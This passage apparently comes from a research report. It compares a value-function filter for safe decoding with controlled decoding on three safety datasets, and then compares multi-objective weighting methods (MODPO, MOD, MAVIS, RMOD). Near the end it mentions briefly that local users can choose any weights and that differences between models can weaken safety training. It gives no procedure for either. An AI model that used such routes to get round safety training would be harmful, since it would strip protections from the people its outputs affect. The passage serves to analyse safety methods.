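An exact value function would also prevent all unsafe answers, because a finished unsafe answer has a value of zero and fails any threshold. This is stricter than other researchers' training methods that require a minimum level of safety on average. In practice, some unsafe answers get through because the value estimates are wrong or none of the sampled tokens meets the threshold.

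Einbinder and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In one experiment, they compared their filter with controlled decoding, which uses the exponential formula, and gave both methods the same value function. The table shows the share of answers judged harmless.

| Data | No guidance | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
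| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

When the researchers added random noise to the value estimates, the filter still did better in nearly every setting. However, they ran controlled decoding at the weakest of the five strengths they used elsewhere to match the two methods' estimated safety constraints. They also allowed the filter to interrupt up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers on the three datasets, in the order shown. The table is therefore little evidence of how safe a model would be if the developer allowed only a few interventions.

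Across a range of settings, the filter kept answers closer to the unguided model's than the other methods did, and it balanced safety and helpfulness about as well or better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labeled the training data for safety and also judged the final answers, so any mistakes about safety could affect both.

Einbinder and colleagues do not build on, test or cite the laboratory's work. Their value function takes the large model's internal activations as input, so unlike weak-to-strong search, it cannot guide a model available only through an ordinary API.

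### Choosing weights during training or at use

Methods for weighing several objectives differ in what developers must train, what must run for each answer, and who can set the weights.

| Method | Training for $n$ objectives | Work while writing | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | $n-1$ reward models, then one language model per weighting | One model | The developer, before training |
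| MOD | $n$ tuned language models | All $n$ models for every token | Whoever runs the program, for each answer |
| MAVIS | $n$ value functions | The large model, plus $n$ value functions on likely tokens | Whoever runs the program, for each answer |
| RMOD | $n$ value functions | Several candidate chunks, each scored by $n$ value functions | The algorithm, for each chunk |

Setting weights while the model writes becomes more attractive as the number of weightings grows. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, MODPO would need 66 language models to offer every combination, but MOD would need only three. A company that wants a single weighting could use MOD or MAVIS to try different weights, then train one model with MODPO for the weighting it prefers.

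With MOD or MAVIS, the provider can let users set the weights freely instead of choosing among ready-made models. This makes sense for humour or length, where the user is usually the best judge, but the person who sets the weight on harmlessness may not be the person who suffers the harm. A provider could fix that weight and let users divide the rest, but an answer's helpfulness could still outweigh its harm. Combining user-set weights with a value filter for safety would avoid this. Einbinder and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each objective as future work.

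A provider can enforce such limits only on a service it runs itself, because anyone who has the component models on their own computer can choose any weights. Researchers at the laboratory warned in 2024 that differences between models can also be used to weaken safety training. Developers who publish these components should therefore consider what people could do by combining them, as well as how safe each is on its own.
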